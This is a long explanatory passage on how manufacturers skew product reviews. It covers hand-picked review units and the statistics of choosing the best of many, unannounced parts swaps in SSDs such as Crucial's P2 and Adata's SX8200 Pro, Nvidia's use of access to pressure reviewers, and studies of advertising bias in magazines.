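Nokian's marketing chief, Antti-Jussi Tähtinen, told a trade magazine that sending special tyres to testers had been "quite normal" in the industry. European Rubber Journal's *Major tire-makers deny Nokian's test-fix claims* reports that Michelin, Continental, Hankook and Bridgestone all denied doing it. Neither side is neutral, since Nokian had just confessed and would look better if the practice were common, while its competitors had good reason to deny taking part.

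The proven cases don't give a rate either, but they suggest that manufacturers can do this for a long time without being caught. Wangers kept his secret for 34 years. TechPowerUp specialises in graphics cards and develops the program that revealed the difference, yet it published reviews of MSI's faster cards for years before anyone compared one with a retail card. There are probably other cases that nobody has found. A count of accusations would not be a good guide to the rate, because the AMD affair shows how easily an accusation of picking can arise when products vary a lot.

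Nokian connected the "dubious" behaviour with the years in which testing organisations asked manufacturers to send them tyres, which hints at when manufacturers are tempted. In the United States, it said, the only tester was an independent consumer organisation that had always bought its tyres from a retailer, and Nokian had never tried to influence tests of the tyres it sold in North America. Nokian was apologising and had reason to present its conduct favourably, but this claim is easy to believe because the company had no way of knowing which tyres the American testers would buy.

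## How far a hand-picked unit can mislead

A manufacturer that picks a good unit without altering it can gain only as much as its units differ from one another. If every graphics card of one model ran at the same speed, the manufacturer would gain nothing by picking one.

Suppose a graphics card model averages 100 frames per second in a game, and the speeds of individual cards follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 percent, or 2 frames per second. About two thirds of the cards then run at 98 to 102 frames per second, and about 95 percent at 96 to 104. The manufacturer measures 20 cards and sends a reviewer the fastest. How much faster than average will it be?

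The best of 20 cards is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.7 percent here, according to the University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics*. The values below for 5 and 10 cards come from the same table, and the value for 100 comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

| Cards the manufacturer measures | Expected lead of the best one, in standard deviations | Expected lead if the standard deviation is 2% |
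|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% |

Testing a small number of cards gives most of the benefit. An employee who tries five cards in an afternoon gains 2.3 percent, while going from 20 cards to 100 adds only another 1.3 points. The advantage is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is half as large for a card model that varies half as much. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the product, so it would also apply to a company that tests 20 private variants of an AI model and publishes the best score.

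### Why picking is worse than bad luck

If a reviewer buys one card in a shop, the expected error is zero, and 95 percent of the time the card will be within 3.9 percent of the model's average.

That 3.9 percent is close to the 3.7 percent from picking, but it is near the limit of ordinary luck, since only one card in 20 is further from the average in either direction. Picking gives 3.7 percent on average and nearly always favours the manufacturer, because the best of 20 cards is slower than average only if all 20 are, which happens about once in a million batches. Picked cards also vary less than ordinary ones. According to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), the best of 20 has a standard deviation only about half that of single units. In the example, nearly all picked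 cards would be between 2 and 6 percent faster than average.

This matters most when a reviewer ranks products. Suppose two models are equally fast on average, and the reviewer buys a card of one model and accepts the manufacturer's best of 20 for the other. The supplied card will win 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 cards is equally likely to be the fastest and 20 of them were in the manufacturer's batch. Even if the supplied model is 3 percent slower on average, its card will still win about six times in ten. If the reviewer had bought both cards, the slower model would have won about one time in seven.

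Testing more cards reduces the error from chance but not the error from hand-picking. Averaging three bought cards lowers the standard deviation from 2 percent to about 1.2 percent, and if ten reviewers each buy a card, the average of their results will usually be within 1.2 percent of the truth. If each of the ten instead receives the best card from a different batch of 20, their average will still be about 3.7 percent too high. Readers will probably trust ten reviews more if they agree, although the reviews agree partly because the manufacturer picked every card the same way. The error would be slightly larger, about 4.1 percent, if the manufacturer sent the ten fastest cards from a single batch of 200.

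Repeating the test on the same card doesn't help either, because it measures that card's speed more exactly, but the reader will buy a different card.

### Why a picked unit is hard to expose

A hand-picked card has ordinary firmware and parts, so a reviewer can only use its speed to judge whether it was picked. But about one shop card in 32 is at least as fast as the typical fastest card in a batch of 20, so the manufacturer can truthfully say that some customers get cards this fast too.

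A reviewer could buy three retail cards and compare them with the press card, but even an ordinary press card would beat all three one time in four. To reduce the chance of a false accusation to one in 20, the reviewer would have to buy 19 cards and see the press card beat every one of them. Even then, the check would often miss a hand-picked card, because the best of the manufacturer's 20 cards would beat all 19 only about half the time.

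A reviewer who already knows that the standard deviation is 2 percent can do slightly better with three cards. The press card would have to beat their average by about 4.5 percent for the difference to meet the usual 95 percent standard. Picking the best of 20 gives an advantage of 3.7 percent on average, so the reviewer would detect the hand-picking less than a third of the time.

Reviewers could detect hand-picked cards much more reliably by working together. Suppose ten reviewers each bought a retail card and compared it with their press card. If the press cards were ordinary, all ten would beat their retail counterparts only about once in a thousand attempts. If each press card were the best from a batch of 20, this would happen about 60 percent of the time. But the reviewers would have to agree in advance to publish every result, and even a clear result would not rule out the possibility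 that the press cards came from a good early batch, as with the AMD cards of 2013.

### How much real products vary

The largest sets of measurements come from supercomputers and data centres, which contain thousands of chips of the same model. In *The Shift from Processor Power Consumption to Performance Variations* (2018), Schuchart, Hackenberg and colleagues tested two generations of Intel processors in a computer at the Technical University of Dresden. They ran LINPACK, a standard test that solves large systems of equations, ten times on each processor and took the median.

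The 1,144 processors of the newer generation, Haswell, averaged 380 billion calculations per second with a standard deviation of 8 billion, or 2.1 percent, which is very close to the figure in the example. The 412 processors of the older generation, Sandy Bridge, averaged 148 billion with a standard deviation of 0.6 billion, or 0.4 percent. A manufacturer picking the best of 20 would gain almost 4 percent with a Haswell and less than 1 percent with a Sandy Bridge.

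Small differences in manufacturing make some chips waste more power than others, and this was as true of the older Sandy Bridge processors as of the Haswells. A wasteful Sandy Bridge ran as fast as the rest but drew more power. The Haswells all drew almost exactly their limit of 120 watts, so the wasteful ones had to slow down. Hand-picking could therefore still have made a Sandy Bridge look better in a test of electricity use, where the best of 20 would have drawn about 3.4 percent less than average.

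Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, measured graphics processors (GPUs) in several American supercomputers, including over 90 percent of the 27,648 in Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They report that Summit's GPUs varied by 8 percent when multiplying large matrices. That figure is the distance between the two whiskers of a box plot. If the results are normally distributed, this distance covers about 5.4 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 1.5 percent.

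A newer measurement shows a much wider spread than Summit's. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, ran a language model on 128 Nvidia L40 GPUs. The fastest was 10.8 percent above the average and the slowest 13.2 percent below it. In a normal sample of that size, the two extremes should be about 5.2 standard deviations apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.6 percent. That figure is rough because it relies on only the two most extreme units.

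| Product | Units measured | Standard deviation | Expected lead of the best of 20 | 95% range for one random unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge processor | 412 | 0.4% | 0.8% | ±0.8% |
| Nvidia V100 GPU in Summit | more than 24,000 | 1.5% | 2.8% | ±2.9% |
| Intel Haswell processor | 1,144 | 2.1% | 3.9% | ±4.1% |
| Nvidia L40 GPU | 128 | 4.6% | 8.6% | ±9.1% |

Some of this variation may come from the building, because a processor in a hot spot can slow down, and a manufacturer couldn't exploit that by choosing which chip to send. But in two studies, most of the difference probably came from the chips themselves. Schuchart and colleagues found no strong link between temperature and speed, apart from a few processors with cooling problems, and Sinha and colleagues found that water cooling evened out the temperatures but not the speeds. The differences also lasted. A typical GPU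 in Summit varied by only 0.12 percent between runs, and slow GPUs tended to stay slow. A manufacturer could therefore pick a fast one and expect it still to be fast when the reviewer tested it.

How much units vary depends on the task as well as the product. On Longhorn, another of the supercomputers, the same kind of GPU varied by 9 percent when multiplying matrices, 14 percent when training an image-recognition model and 1 percent when ranking web pages, a task limited by memory speed. By the same conversion, the best of 20 would lead by about 3.1, 4.8 and 0.3 percent, respectively.

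Fewer measurements exist for consumer products, but they support the same conclusion. PC Gamer's *All Intel i9 10900Ks are created equal* describes a test of 30 desktop processors from a single batch. Their peak power ranged from 232 to 278 watts. The best of 20 such chips would draw roughly 21 watts less than average, which could noticeably change a reviewer's verdict on heat and fan noise. Guru Prasad Srinivasa of the University at Buffalo found that two smartphones of the same model could differ by 10 percent in performance and 12 percent in energy use.

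A spread of 2 percent is therefore a reasonable guess for a modern chip under heavy load, but a tester shouldn't assume it for any particular product. Measuring the actual spread doesn't always take hundreds of units. The rental company Lensrentals scored nearly 50 camera lens models on how much their copies varied, using ten copies of each. According to its *Measuring Lens Variance* (2015), the score changed very little after the fifth copy.

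### Where the bell curve fails

Real distributions often have a longer tail on the slow side. A few of the Haswells reached only about 340 billion calculations per second, five standard deviations below the mean, probably because of poor cooling. The fastest reached about 400 billion, only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a normal distribution would predict about 3.3 for a group that large. The calculation may therefore overstate how much a manufacturer can gain by picking from a very large batch. It also doesn't account for defects. Lensrentals (2013) distinguishes a bad copy from ordinary variation because it is much worse than the normal range would allow.

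Some graphics cards had such a defect in 2025. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 Cards Spotted with Missing ROPs* (2025) describes a Zotac RTX 5090 with 168 working ROPs, the units that finish each pixel, instead of 176. In the game Elden Ring, it was 5.6 percent slower than Nvidia's own version of the card. The site had already noticed that its card was a little slow and had checked the clock speeds, power and cooling, but it found the missing units only after a reader reported the same fault. Another reviewer, ComputerBase, had a card of the same model without the fault. Nvidia said the fault affected less than 0.5 percent of RTX 5090 and 5070 Ti cards and reduced their graphics performance by 4 percent on average.

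The loss is about as large as the gain from picking the best of 20, but the fault was easy to prove once someone looked, because a free program displays the number of ROPs. A manufacturer that picks its fastest card for reviewers will almost never send one with this fault, so those reviewers are less likely than customers to discover it.

Products can also vary from batch to batch. Nvidia later found the same fault in an early production build of the RTX 5080, so a buyer's risk depended partly on when the factory had made the card. Different factories or suppliers can also shift the average. Three units from one shop may all come from the same batch, which makes their average less reliable. If the batch averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent and the units within a batch have one of 1.3 percent, the standard deviation across all units is still about 2 percent. But the average of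 three units from one batch has a standard deviation of 1.7 percent, compared with 1.2 percent if each unit comes from a different batch. A tester can reduce the problem by buying from different shops, preferably some weeks apart.

### How many units a tester needs

Testing one unit of each model is enough when the difference between the models is much larger than the variation within each. If the standard deviation within each model is 2 percent, two cards from equally fast models will differ by less than 5.5 percent in 95 cases out of 100. A 20 percent difference is too large to be plausibly explained by luck or by picking the best of 20 cards.

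One unit can also reveal a trait that every unit shares. A photographer complained to Lensrentals that all three copies he had tried of a certain lens were slightly tilted. The company had tested more than 60 copies, and all were tilted. His first copy was therefore typical of the model, though he couldn't have known that when he had tried only one.

Ranking products that perform similarly takes far more units. To bring the margin of error on the difference between two models down to 1 percent, a tester would have to buy about 31 of each. Lensrentals compared several copies of three 100mm lenses and found that one Canon model was a bit sharper on average, but a reviewer with a single copy could easily get one no sharper than its rivals. A tester who can afford only one or two units should call such results a tie. Testers should also try more units when one does badly. EU authorities checking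 energy labels test three more when the first one fails.

No tester can buy enough units to find rare faults reliably. If one card in 200 is defective, a tester would need about 600 cards to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective card. With three cards, the tester would miss the fault more than 98 percent of the time. Owner surveys and readers who check their own cards are much better at finding such faults.

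## Parts changed after the reviews are published

Test results from several purchased units apply to a model only as long as the manufacturer keeps making it the same way. Several makers of solid-state drives (SSDs), which store a computer's files on memory chips, have quietly changed the parts inside a drive after the reviews were published. Reviewers and the first customers got the same version, but later customers got a different one. The difference in performance could be far larger than anything a manufacturer gains by picking a good unit. The best of 20 chips is usually a few percent faster than average, whereas one of these changes cut a drive's file-copying speed to a quarter of what it had been.

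### Why an SSD is easy to change

The most important parts of an SSD are the flash memory, which holds the data, and the controller, a small processor that moves the data in and out. TLC flash stores three bits in each memory cell and QLC flash stores four, so a maker needs fewer QLC chips for the same capacity and pays less. But QLC is slower to write to and wears out sooner. A drive with fewer, higher-capacity chips also tends to be slower, because the controller gets much of its speed by working on many chips at once.

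Buyers can rarely tell which parts they are getting. When Adata changed the controller in its XPG SX8200 Pro in 2020, it listed the controller on the specification sheet only as "SMI", meaning Silicon Motion, and gave speeds of up to 3,500 MB per second for reading and up to 3,000 for writing. The product page from XPG, Adata's gaming brand, lists an "SM2262" controller and "3D TLC" flash, but that still covers more than one controller and flash from several suppliers. A maker that doesn't specify an exact part can replace it without making its specification sheet false.

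Short tests often miss such a change because of the write cache. Most SSDs first write incoming data to an area of flash where each cell holds only one bit, which is much faster, and move it to ordinary storage later. When Guru3D reviewed Western Digital's Blue SN550, the drive took 15 to 20 GB at full speed and then slowed to about 850 MB per second. It recovered after a few minutes or even seconds. A test that writes only a few gigabytes therefore measures the speed of the cache, and most advertised write speeds are also cache speeds. A maker can put much slower flash behind the cache and still reach the advertised speed.

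### Crucial's P2

In 2021 Crucial, a brand of the chip maker Micron, replaced the TLC flash in its P2 drive with QLC but kept the controller, the name and the product number. Tom's Hardware's *Unsavory Flash Swap* compares a later 500 GB drive with the one the site reviewed at launch. The packages looked almost identical, but under the label the new drive had four pieces of flash silicon instead of 16, each with four times the capacity.

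| Crucial P2, 500 GB | Launch version (TLC) | Later version (QLC) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the write cache | 24 GB | about 135 GB |
| Writing to the cache | 1,850 MB per second | 1,160 MB per second |
| Writing once the cache is full | 450 MB per second | 40 MB per second |
| Copying a 50 GB folder | roughly 400 MB per second | 98 MB per second |

The larger cache could hide the slower flash even in a fairly long test. Starting with an empty cache, the new drive would write 100 GB in about a minute and a half at these speeds, while the old one would take three minutes. A tester who stopped there might call the change an improvement. But writing 200 GB would take the new drive 29 minutes and the old one less than seven.

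The 50 GB folder should also have fitted in the cache, but it copied slowly. This was probably because the reviewer had half filled the drive beforehand, which usually leaves less room for the cache. In a test of light everyday work, the new drive scored only a few points lower and loaded a game 0.05 seconds faster. In a more demanding version of that test, it was about 40 percent slower.

Crucial replied that the P2 still met its specifications, because it had allowed for QLC flash when it wrote them. The new drive did meet the specified write speed, reaching 1,160 MB per second when the company had rated the 500 GB model at up to 940. But the reply also means that Crucial had left room for the slower flash before the first reviews appeared. Tom's Hardware had noticed at the time that its drive wrote at over 1,800 MB per second, almost twice the rating, and felt uneasy about it. When a product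 beats its specification by that much, a reviewer should probably warn readers that the maker has promised only the lower figure.

According to Galaxus, Crucial updated the P2's data sheet but kept the same name and packaging. Tom's Hardware put the P2 on its "do not buy" list.

### Adata's SX8200 Pro

The Adata change was found in a drive that Adata itself had supplied. A reader had asked the website ServeTheHome to test the SX8200 Pro, and Adata sent one. ServeTheHome's *ADATA XPG SX8200 Pro 1TB NVMe SSD Review* notes that the model number printed on the controller was SM2262G, while earlier reviews had shown an SM2262EN. Adata told the reviewer that the two versions performed the same, but he couldn't check this because he had never tested the old one. Adata may not have been trying to hide the change, since it sent the new version to a reviewer.

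A post on Reddit then drew wider attention to the change. Owners sent in identification data from their drives, and Tom's Hardware's *Adata Switches to Slower Controller, NAND on SX8200 Pro* used this data to confirm that the new controller ran at 575 MHz. The controller in the site's own launch drive ran at 650 MHz. For comparison, the site bought a new drive from a retailer and asked Adata for another. Tom's Hardware's *Not-So-Solid State* gives the results for all three 1 TB drives, which had the same name, model number and sticker.

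| How the site got the drive | Controller speed | Flash | Write cache | Copying files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received at launch | 650 MHz | Intel-Micron, 64-layer TLC | 160 GB | (baseline) |
| From Adata, on request | 575 MHz | Micron, 96-layer TLC | 160 GB | 11 to 12% slower |
| Bought from a retailer | 575 MHz | Samsung, 64-layer TLC | about 12 GB | up to 41% slower |

The drive from Adata was much closer to the original than the shop-bought one. With only one of each, it is impossible to tell whether Adata chose it for that reason. But if the site had relied on the supplied drive alone, it would have told readers that they might lose about 12 percent of performance when copying files, when some were losing three times as much.

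Adata said that Silicon Motion had designed the SM2262G for a customer who cared about durability, so the switch would make the drives last longer. But the company did not lengthen the warranty or raise the endurance rating. It also said it did not guarantee a particular controller or brand of flash, only that every drive would "perform to spec". In the site's tests, the shop-bought drive did not reach the advertised speeds of "up to" 3,500 and 3,000 MB per second, though that wording makes it hard to call this a broken promise.

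By early 2021 Tom's Hardware had listed as many as five versions of the XPG SX8200 Pro. According to AleksandarK in *ADATA Explains Changes with XPG SX8200 Pro SSD*, Adata responded that 64-layer flash was hard to obtain, and that since December 2020 it had been shipping the original version of the 1 TB and 2 TB drives to the United States. That assurance did not cover buyers in other countries.

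### Western Digital's Blue SN550

In 2021 the Chinese hardware site Expreview compared an older and a newer version of Western Digital's Blue SN550 drive and found different markings on the flash chips and different firmware. Both versions wrote at more than 2,000 MB per second until they had filled the 12 GB cache. After that, the old drive wrote at 610 MB per second and the new one at 390, as TechSpot reported. On long writes, the new drive was therefore only slightly faster than Western Digital's cheaper Green SN350, which wrote at 376 MB per second.

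The loss may have been larger than these figures suggest. Expreview measured 610 MB per second on the original drive while copying 100 GB of files, but KitGuru had measured an average of 871 on the original 1 TB drive once its cache was full, and Guru3D's figure was similar. A buyer complaining on the manufacturer's forum also reported about 850 before the change and less than 400 after. Once the cache was full, the new version wrote 36 percent more slowly than the old one based on Expreview's figure for the old version, and 55 percent more slowly based on KitGuru's.

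Western Digital confirmed that in June 2021 it had replaced the flash in the WD Blue SN550 and updated the firmware and data sheet. HotHardware's *Western Digital Promises Greater Transparency After Sly Switch To Slower NAND* quotes the company's promise to introduce a new model number "whenever any related published specifications are impacted". Brosdahl's *Western Digital Offers to Replace WD Blue SN550 SSDs That Perform Worse* reports that the company also offered to help replace drives under warranty that did not "meet performance requirements".

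Both offers depend on what Western Digital counts as a specification. It had rated the drive's write speed at 1,950 MB per second, and the new version still reached that speed until its cache filled. If the company counts only that figure, it could make the same change again without a new model number.

Western Digital had already faced a similar dispute over its hard drives. Blocks and Files recalled that in April 2020 some of the company's Red drives were revealed to use a slower recording method, and TechSpot reports that class-action lawsuits followed. A lawsuit over an SSD might be harder to win if the maker had advertised only a top speed and never specified which flash memory it used.

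### The case for changing parts

Manufacturers have good reasons to change parts. A company like Adata buys its controllers and flash from others, and if a supplier runs short, Adata may have to use a different chip or run out of drives to sell. Chip makers also stop producing old flash. Crucial moved its MX500 drive to newer flash when production of 64-layer flash ended. Samsung's 850 EVO became faster and more efficient after a similar change, and Samsung sent the new version to reviewers. A rule against changing any part would have prevented these improvements.

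Many customers would also never notice a slower drive. One owner of the slower Adata model commented that he noticed no difference when using it. Someone who mostly writes letters and browses the web may reasonably prefer a cheap drive with QLC flash to a more expensive one with TLC.

But these arguments for changing parts don't justify keeping quiet about the change. The shortage argument is also weaker for Crucial, whose parent company makes its own flash. Makers hold drives for data centres to tighter standards because those customers insist on consistent parts. The manufacturer Apacer told PCWorld in a survey that it might change components in its consumer drives but would not in its industrial ones.

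The other answers to PCWorld varied. Silicon Power admitted changing parts but promised to meet its performance claims, OWC and Fledging said they changed the model number, and Sabrent and SK Hynix said they kept the same components. Samsung and Kingston declined to comment.

A new part number helps buyers only if they notice it. In 2021 Samsung changed the controller and flash in its 970 EVO Plus and gave the drive a new part number, but kept the name. TechPowerUp's *Et tu, Samsung?* (2021) reports that the cache of the 1 TB model grew from 42 to 115 GB, while the write speed with a full cache fell from about 1,500 to 800 MB per second. A reader estimated that the new version would be faster for writes up to about 150 GB and slower for larger ones. Most people would gain from this change, but someone who regularly copies large video files would lose, and to find out they would have to compare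 the drive's 12-character part number with the one in a review.

The practice has continued. Kingston sold its budget NV2 drive with several controllers and types of flash. In 2024 it listed the successor, the NV3, without naming the controller or the exact flash.

A new shortage has since given makers more reason to substitute parts. By December 2025, PC makers were planning to fit smaller SSDs, according to TrendForce's *NAND Flash “Dry Year” Looms* (2025). Warwick (2026), in *State of play*, reported price increases of 220 percent. The pressure may now be easing a little, since Ferreira (2026), in *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper*, reported that spot prices for consumer flash fell 20 percent in November.

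The shortage can also change a product that contains an SSD. Morales (2026), in *Chinese YMTC SSDs make their way into retail Lenovo laptops*, reports that a reviewer found a drive from the Chinese flash maker YMTC in a Lenovo ThinkBook 14 and rated it below average for an office laptop. The same laptop can come with quite different drives depending on region and configuration, according to *Your new laptop might have an SSD brand you've never heard of* (2026). A tester who buys the laptop in one country may therefore not be testing what a reader in another will get, though this doesn't prove that Lenovo replaced a better drive after good reviews.

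### Buying the same product again

Buying anonymously does not solve this problem by itself. A tester who bought a Crucial P2 in a shop on launch day would have got the same fast version as the reviewers, and her result would have gone out of date when theirs did. Measuring the same drive again later wouldn't help, because it would still contain the old parts. RTINGS can use its stored televisions to find out what a software update has done, but a tester has to buy another unit to find changed parts.

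Testers seem to have examined these SSDs because of a tip or a suspicion, not on a regular schedule. Tom's Hardware, for example, bought the Adata drive because of owners' reports. According to Nokian, the most important tyre testers do buy the same model again later. Buying products again on a regular schedule would reveal changes that nobody reports, but slowly. If a tester bought every recommended product again once a year, a change would go unnoticed for six months on average.

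It makes more sense to watch for signs of a change and buy when one appears. Useful signs include a new part number, a new firmware version or a revised data sheet. Western Digital updated its data sheet in June 2021, before Expreview's findings became known. An unusual price cut could mean that the maker has found cheaper parts, or equally that a competitor has cut its price. A shortage of a key component is a reason to check a whole product category.

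One new purchase may not be enough to detect a change, because old and new versions can be on sale together. Some buyers of Adata drives were still getting the original controller in October 2020, after others had received the slower one. If a third of the drives in the shops have new parts, a tester who buys one will miss the change two times out of three. She would need to buy eight, from different batches, for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one with the new parts.

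Owners can do much of this searching for free, since they can often identify the controller with ordinary diagnostic software, without opening the computer. TechPowerUp, which keeps a public database of SSDs, warns of "unannounced flash/controller changes" on its SX8200 Pro page. Once owners have identified a new version, a tester needs to buy only that one and run it beside the old drive. Nobody can make this comparison with a hosted AI model after the operator has replaced it.

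Reviewers can also help by publishing the controller, flash and firmware version of the unit they tested. A buyer could then compare a new drive with the review while there was still time to return it, as some of Adata's customers did.

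## Access to review units as pressure on reviewers

A review can mislead readers if the reviewer is afraid of losing early access, even when the review unit is identical to the ones in shops. Graphics card reviewers face this pressure every few months, when the next card comes out.

### Influence without a threat

The risk of losing access can affect a review even if the manufacturer never mentions it. A reviewer who knows that a colleague lost access after a harsh verdict may soften a sentence or decide that a minor fault isn't worth mentioning, perhaps without noticing.

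Even if no reviewer gives in to pressure, the manufacturer can change what readers see by choosing who gets a unit. Suppose that, of ten honest reviewers, five care most about a card's new features and would give it 8 out of 10, while five care most about the price and would give it 6. If all ten get the card early, readers on launch day see an average score of 7. If the manufacturer supplies only the five who like new features, readers see an average of 8, even though no reviewer has changed their score. This is like picking the fastest of 20 cards, except that the manufacturer picks the reviewers. Their past reviews are public, so this is easy to do.

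A manufacturer can also press reviewers to run the tests in which its product does best. Every number in the review may be correct, but the reader still gets the wrong impression. Nvidia, which designs GeForce graphics cards, has had two public disputes with reviewers about this.

### Nvidia and Hardware Unboxed

On December 11, 2020, the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed announced that Nvidia would no longer send it Founders Edition cards, which Nvidia sells under its own name. Bryan Del Rizzo, a senior PR manager at Nvidia, had explained the decision in an email to Steve Walton, one of the two people who run the channel.

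Del Rizzo complained that the channel's reviews focused "singularly on rasterization", the fast method that most games use to draw a scene. He wanted more coverage of Nvidia's other technologies, especially ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through the scene. This looks more realistic but slows the game down. According to a copy of the email posted on SweClockers, Nvidia was giving its cards to outlets that recognised "the features that are important to gamers". The channel could still get early drivers (the software that runs a card) and could ask for samples from Nvidia's partners, which build their own versions of each card. Nvidia would reconsider "should your editorial direction change".

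In the email, Nvidia asked for a different emphasis. It did not ask for a higher score or accuse Walton of measuring anything wrongly. But emphasis can determine which card a reviewer recommends. Nvidia's cards were better at ray tracing than AMD's at the time, so a review that gave ray tracing more weight would have favoured Nvidia.

Walton had a good reason to emphasize rasterization. In *The ugly side of Nvidia*, Lal and Franco put the share of games on Steam, the main shop for PC games, that used only rasterization at 99 percent. They also pointed out that Nvidia was advertising one of its technologies with a quotation from Hardware Unboxed, "Extremely impressive". Lal and Franco were not neutral, because they were writing for TechSpot, which publishes written versions of the channel's reviews.

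Hardware Unboxed replied that losing the cards would not affect its reviews, and that other companies had cut it off before. Other reviewers with large audiences protested loudly on its behalf. The channel Gamers Nexus said that viewers would now suspect anyone who covered ray tracing of doing so to please Nvidia. Nvidia apologised and withdrew the decision less than 48 hours after the announcement.

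The quick reversal is only partly reassuring. A small website would probably not have had such influential supporters, and Nvidia could have stopped sending cards without giving a reason. Lal and Franco wrote that this had already happened to many outlets, with the company ignoring the reviewer. Franco (2025) later wrote in *Nvidia's RTX 5060 launch and the erosion of independent GPU reviews* that Nvidia had offered the channel money for favourable coverage in 2019, about a year before the email, and that Walton had declined.

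### The RTX 5060

In 2025 the dispute was about drivers. Nvidia put the GeForce RTX 5060, a $299 card, on sale on May 19, when many reviewers were in Taipei for the Computex trade fair. Some already had the card from one of Nvidia's partners, but most could not get a driver for it until that day. Reviewers usually got a driver one or two weeks before they could publish, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5060 is up to 25% faster than RTX 4060*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia RTX 5060 review live* (2025) reports that its reviewer had had a card from MSI for weeks but no driver to test it with.

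A few outlets did get the driver early, including GameStar in Germany, ASCII in Japan, GamesRadar and Tom's Guide. They could publish "previews" before the launch if they accepted Nvidia's conditions, which GameStar described to its readers and Heise's *Nvidia significantly influences early tests of the GeForce RTX 5060* sets out. The outlets could test only five games, with settings that Nvidia had chosen, and could compare the new card only with the much older RTX 3060 and RTX 2060 Super. They also had to switch on multi-frame generation, which the two older cards don't support. It uses AI to insert three artificial frames between every two that the card renders.

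If an old card and a new one each render 40 frames per second, multi-frame generation could let the new card display nearly 160. A bar chart of displayed frame rates would then make the new card look almost four times as fast. The motion would look smoother, but the game would respond no faster to the player's mouse.

The conditions also ruled out comparing the new card with the RTX 4060, which it replaced. After the launch, Hardware Unboxed found the RTX 5060 about 20 percent faster than the RTX 4060 on average across 18 games (Hollister, 2025, *Nvidia’s RTX 5060 review debacle should be a wake-up call*). That is a respectable gain, but the charts in some previews had suggested a much larger one.

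Either Nvidia did not give every outlet the same conditions or not every outlet kept to them. ASCII tested only three games but included the RTX 4060. With both cards inserting one artificial frame at a time, it found the new card 16 to 25 percent faster, close to what Hardware Unboxed measured later. So a reviewer with early access could still publish a useful result, and the harm came from the restrictions on comparisons.

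Nvidia said little in its defence. At a press briefing on May 14, Hollister of The Verge asked whether there would be no reviews before the card went on sale. Ben Berraondo, who runs GeForce public relations, answered that units would be available from May 19. When another journalist asked about the driver, Berraondo said it would be "available to everyone" on that date, without mentioning that some outlets would get it sooner. Franco reports that Nvidia also told TechSpot that launch-day reviews mattered less because the card was not aimed at enthusiasts who read them. Many buyers probably do get this kind of card in a ready-made PC without reading reviews, but that does not justify keeping reviews from the others.

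The outlets that accepted the conditions got a preview and, according to PC Gamer, could also publish full reviews as soon as the embargo ended on launch day, while PC Gamer's own reviewer was still waiting to start testing. The advantage of accepting was clear without Nvidia having to threaten PC Gamer.

Gamers Nexus accused Nvidia of threatening to cut off the outlet's access to Nvidia's experts on cooling and latency (the delay before a game responds) unless it published comparisons using multi-frame generation. Its editor, Steve Burke, said he had recordings of the calls and was prepared to release them. Nvidia did not respond to Hollister's repeated questions about the accusation. The accusation is weaker evidence than the account of the preview conditions, which came from an outlet that had accepted them.

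Games publishers have used access in the same way. Stephen Totilo, then editor-in-chief of the website Kotaku, wrote in November 2015 that Bethesda and Ubisoft had stopped sending it review copies and answering its questions. Kotaku had annoyed both companies by reporting on their unannounced games. A reviewer can therefore lose access over a colleague's news story, just as Ferrari stopped lending cars to Chris Harris over an article about its press cars.

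### Measuring commercial pressure

Economists who have measured commercial pressure on reviewers have mostly studied advertising. In *Do Ads Influence Editors*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) studied mutual fund recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines and two newspapers. Funds suit such a study because their fees and returns are public. Reuter and Zitzewitz asked whether publications were more likely to recommend funds from companies that had advertised more with them over the previous year. They compared funds of the same type and controlled for past returns, fees, size, ratings and the company's advertising elsewhere.

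Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney all recommended their advertisers' funds more often than these other factors would predict. For an average fund, $1 million of advertising in SmartMoney was associated with an increase in the chance of a favourable mention from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. On Money's annual list of 100 funds, eight or nine places seem to have gone to advertisers' funds that would otherwise have just missed the list. In the other two magazines, more than a fifth of the favourable mentions seem to have been due to advertising.

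The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal showed no such favouritism. Fund companies supplied between 15 and 28 percent of the magazines' advertising revenue, but less than 4 percent of either newspaper's. If relying on a manufacturer for review units has the same effect, a channel that mostly reviews graphics cards is under more pressure from Nvidia than a newspaper that reviews one card a year.

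The favouritism cost readers little, because the funds it displaced would have earned about the same returns. Consumer Reports takes no advertising, but its readers did no better. The American share funds it recommended earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for risk.

Reuter had earlier compared the magazine Wine Spectator, which accepts advertising, with Wine Advocate, which does not. Advertisers' wines scored slightly higher in Wine Spectator than their Wine Advocate scores would predict, although Wine Spectator says it tastes wines blind. About half of the difference was linked to Wine Spectator's selective retasting of advertisers' wines. A manufacturer gains in the same way by asking for a retest only after a bad result.

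Car magazines are closer to product testing. *Media bias and advertising* (Dewenter and Heimeshoff, 2014) examined reviews in a leading German car magazine, which IPdigIT (2014) identifies as Auto, Motor und Sport. It used the cars' technical characteristics to separate the effect of car quality from that of advertising, and found that more advertising led to higher test scores. *More ads more revs* (Dewenter and Heimeshoff, 2015) found that more advertising also made two German magazines more likely to review a manufacturer's cars. Some of this might be an effect of free access, because a company that advertises heavily may also lend more cars.

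Advertising can affect safety news too. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, a study of American newspapers from 2000 to 2014, found that they gave less coverage to safety recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly. Readers' tastes don't easily explain this, since readers would presumably want to know if their car was dangerous.

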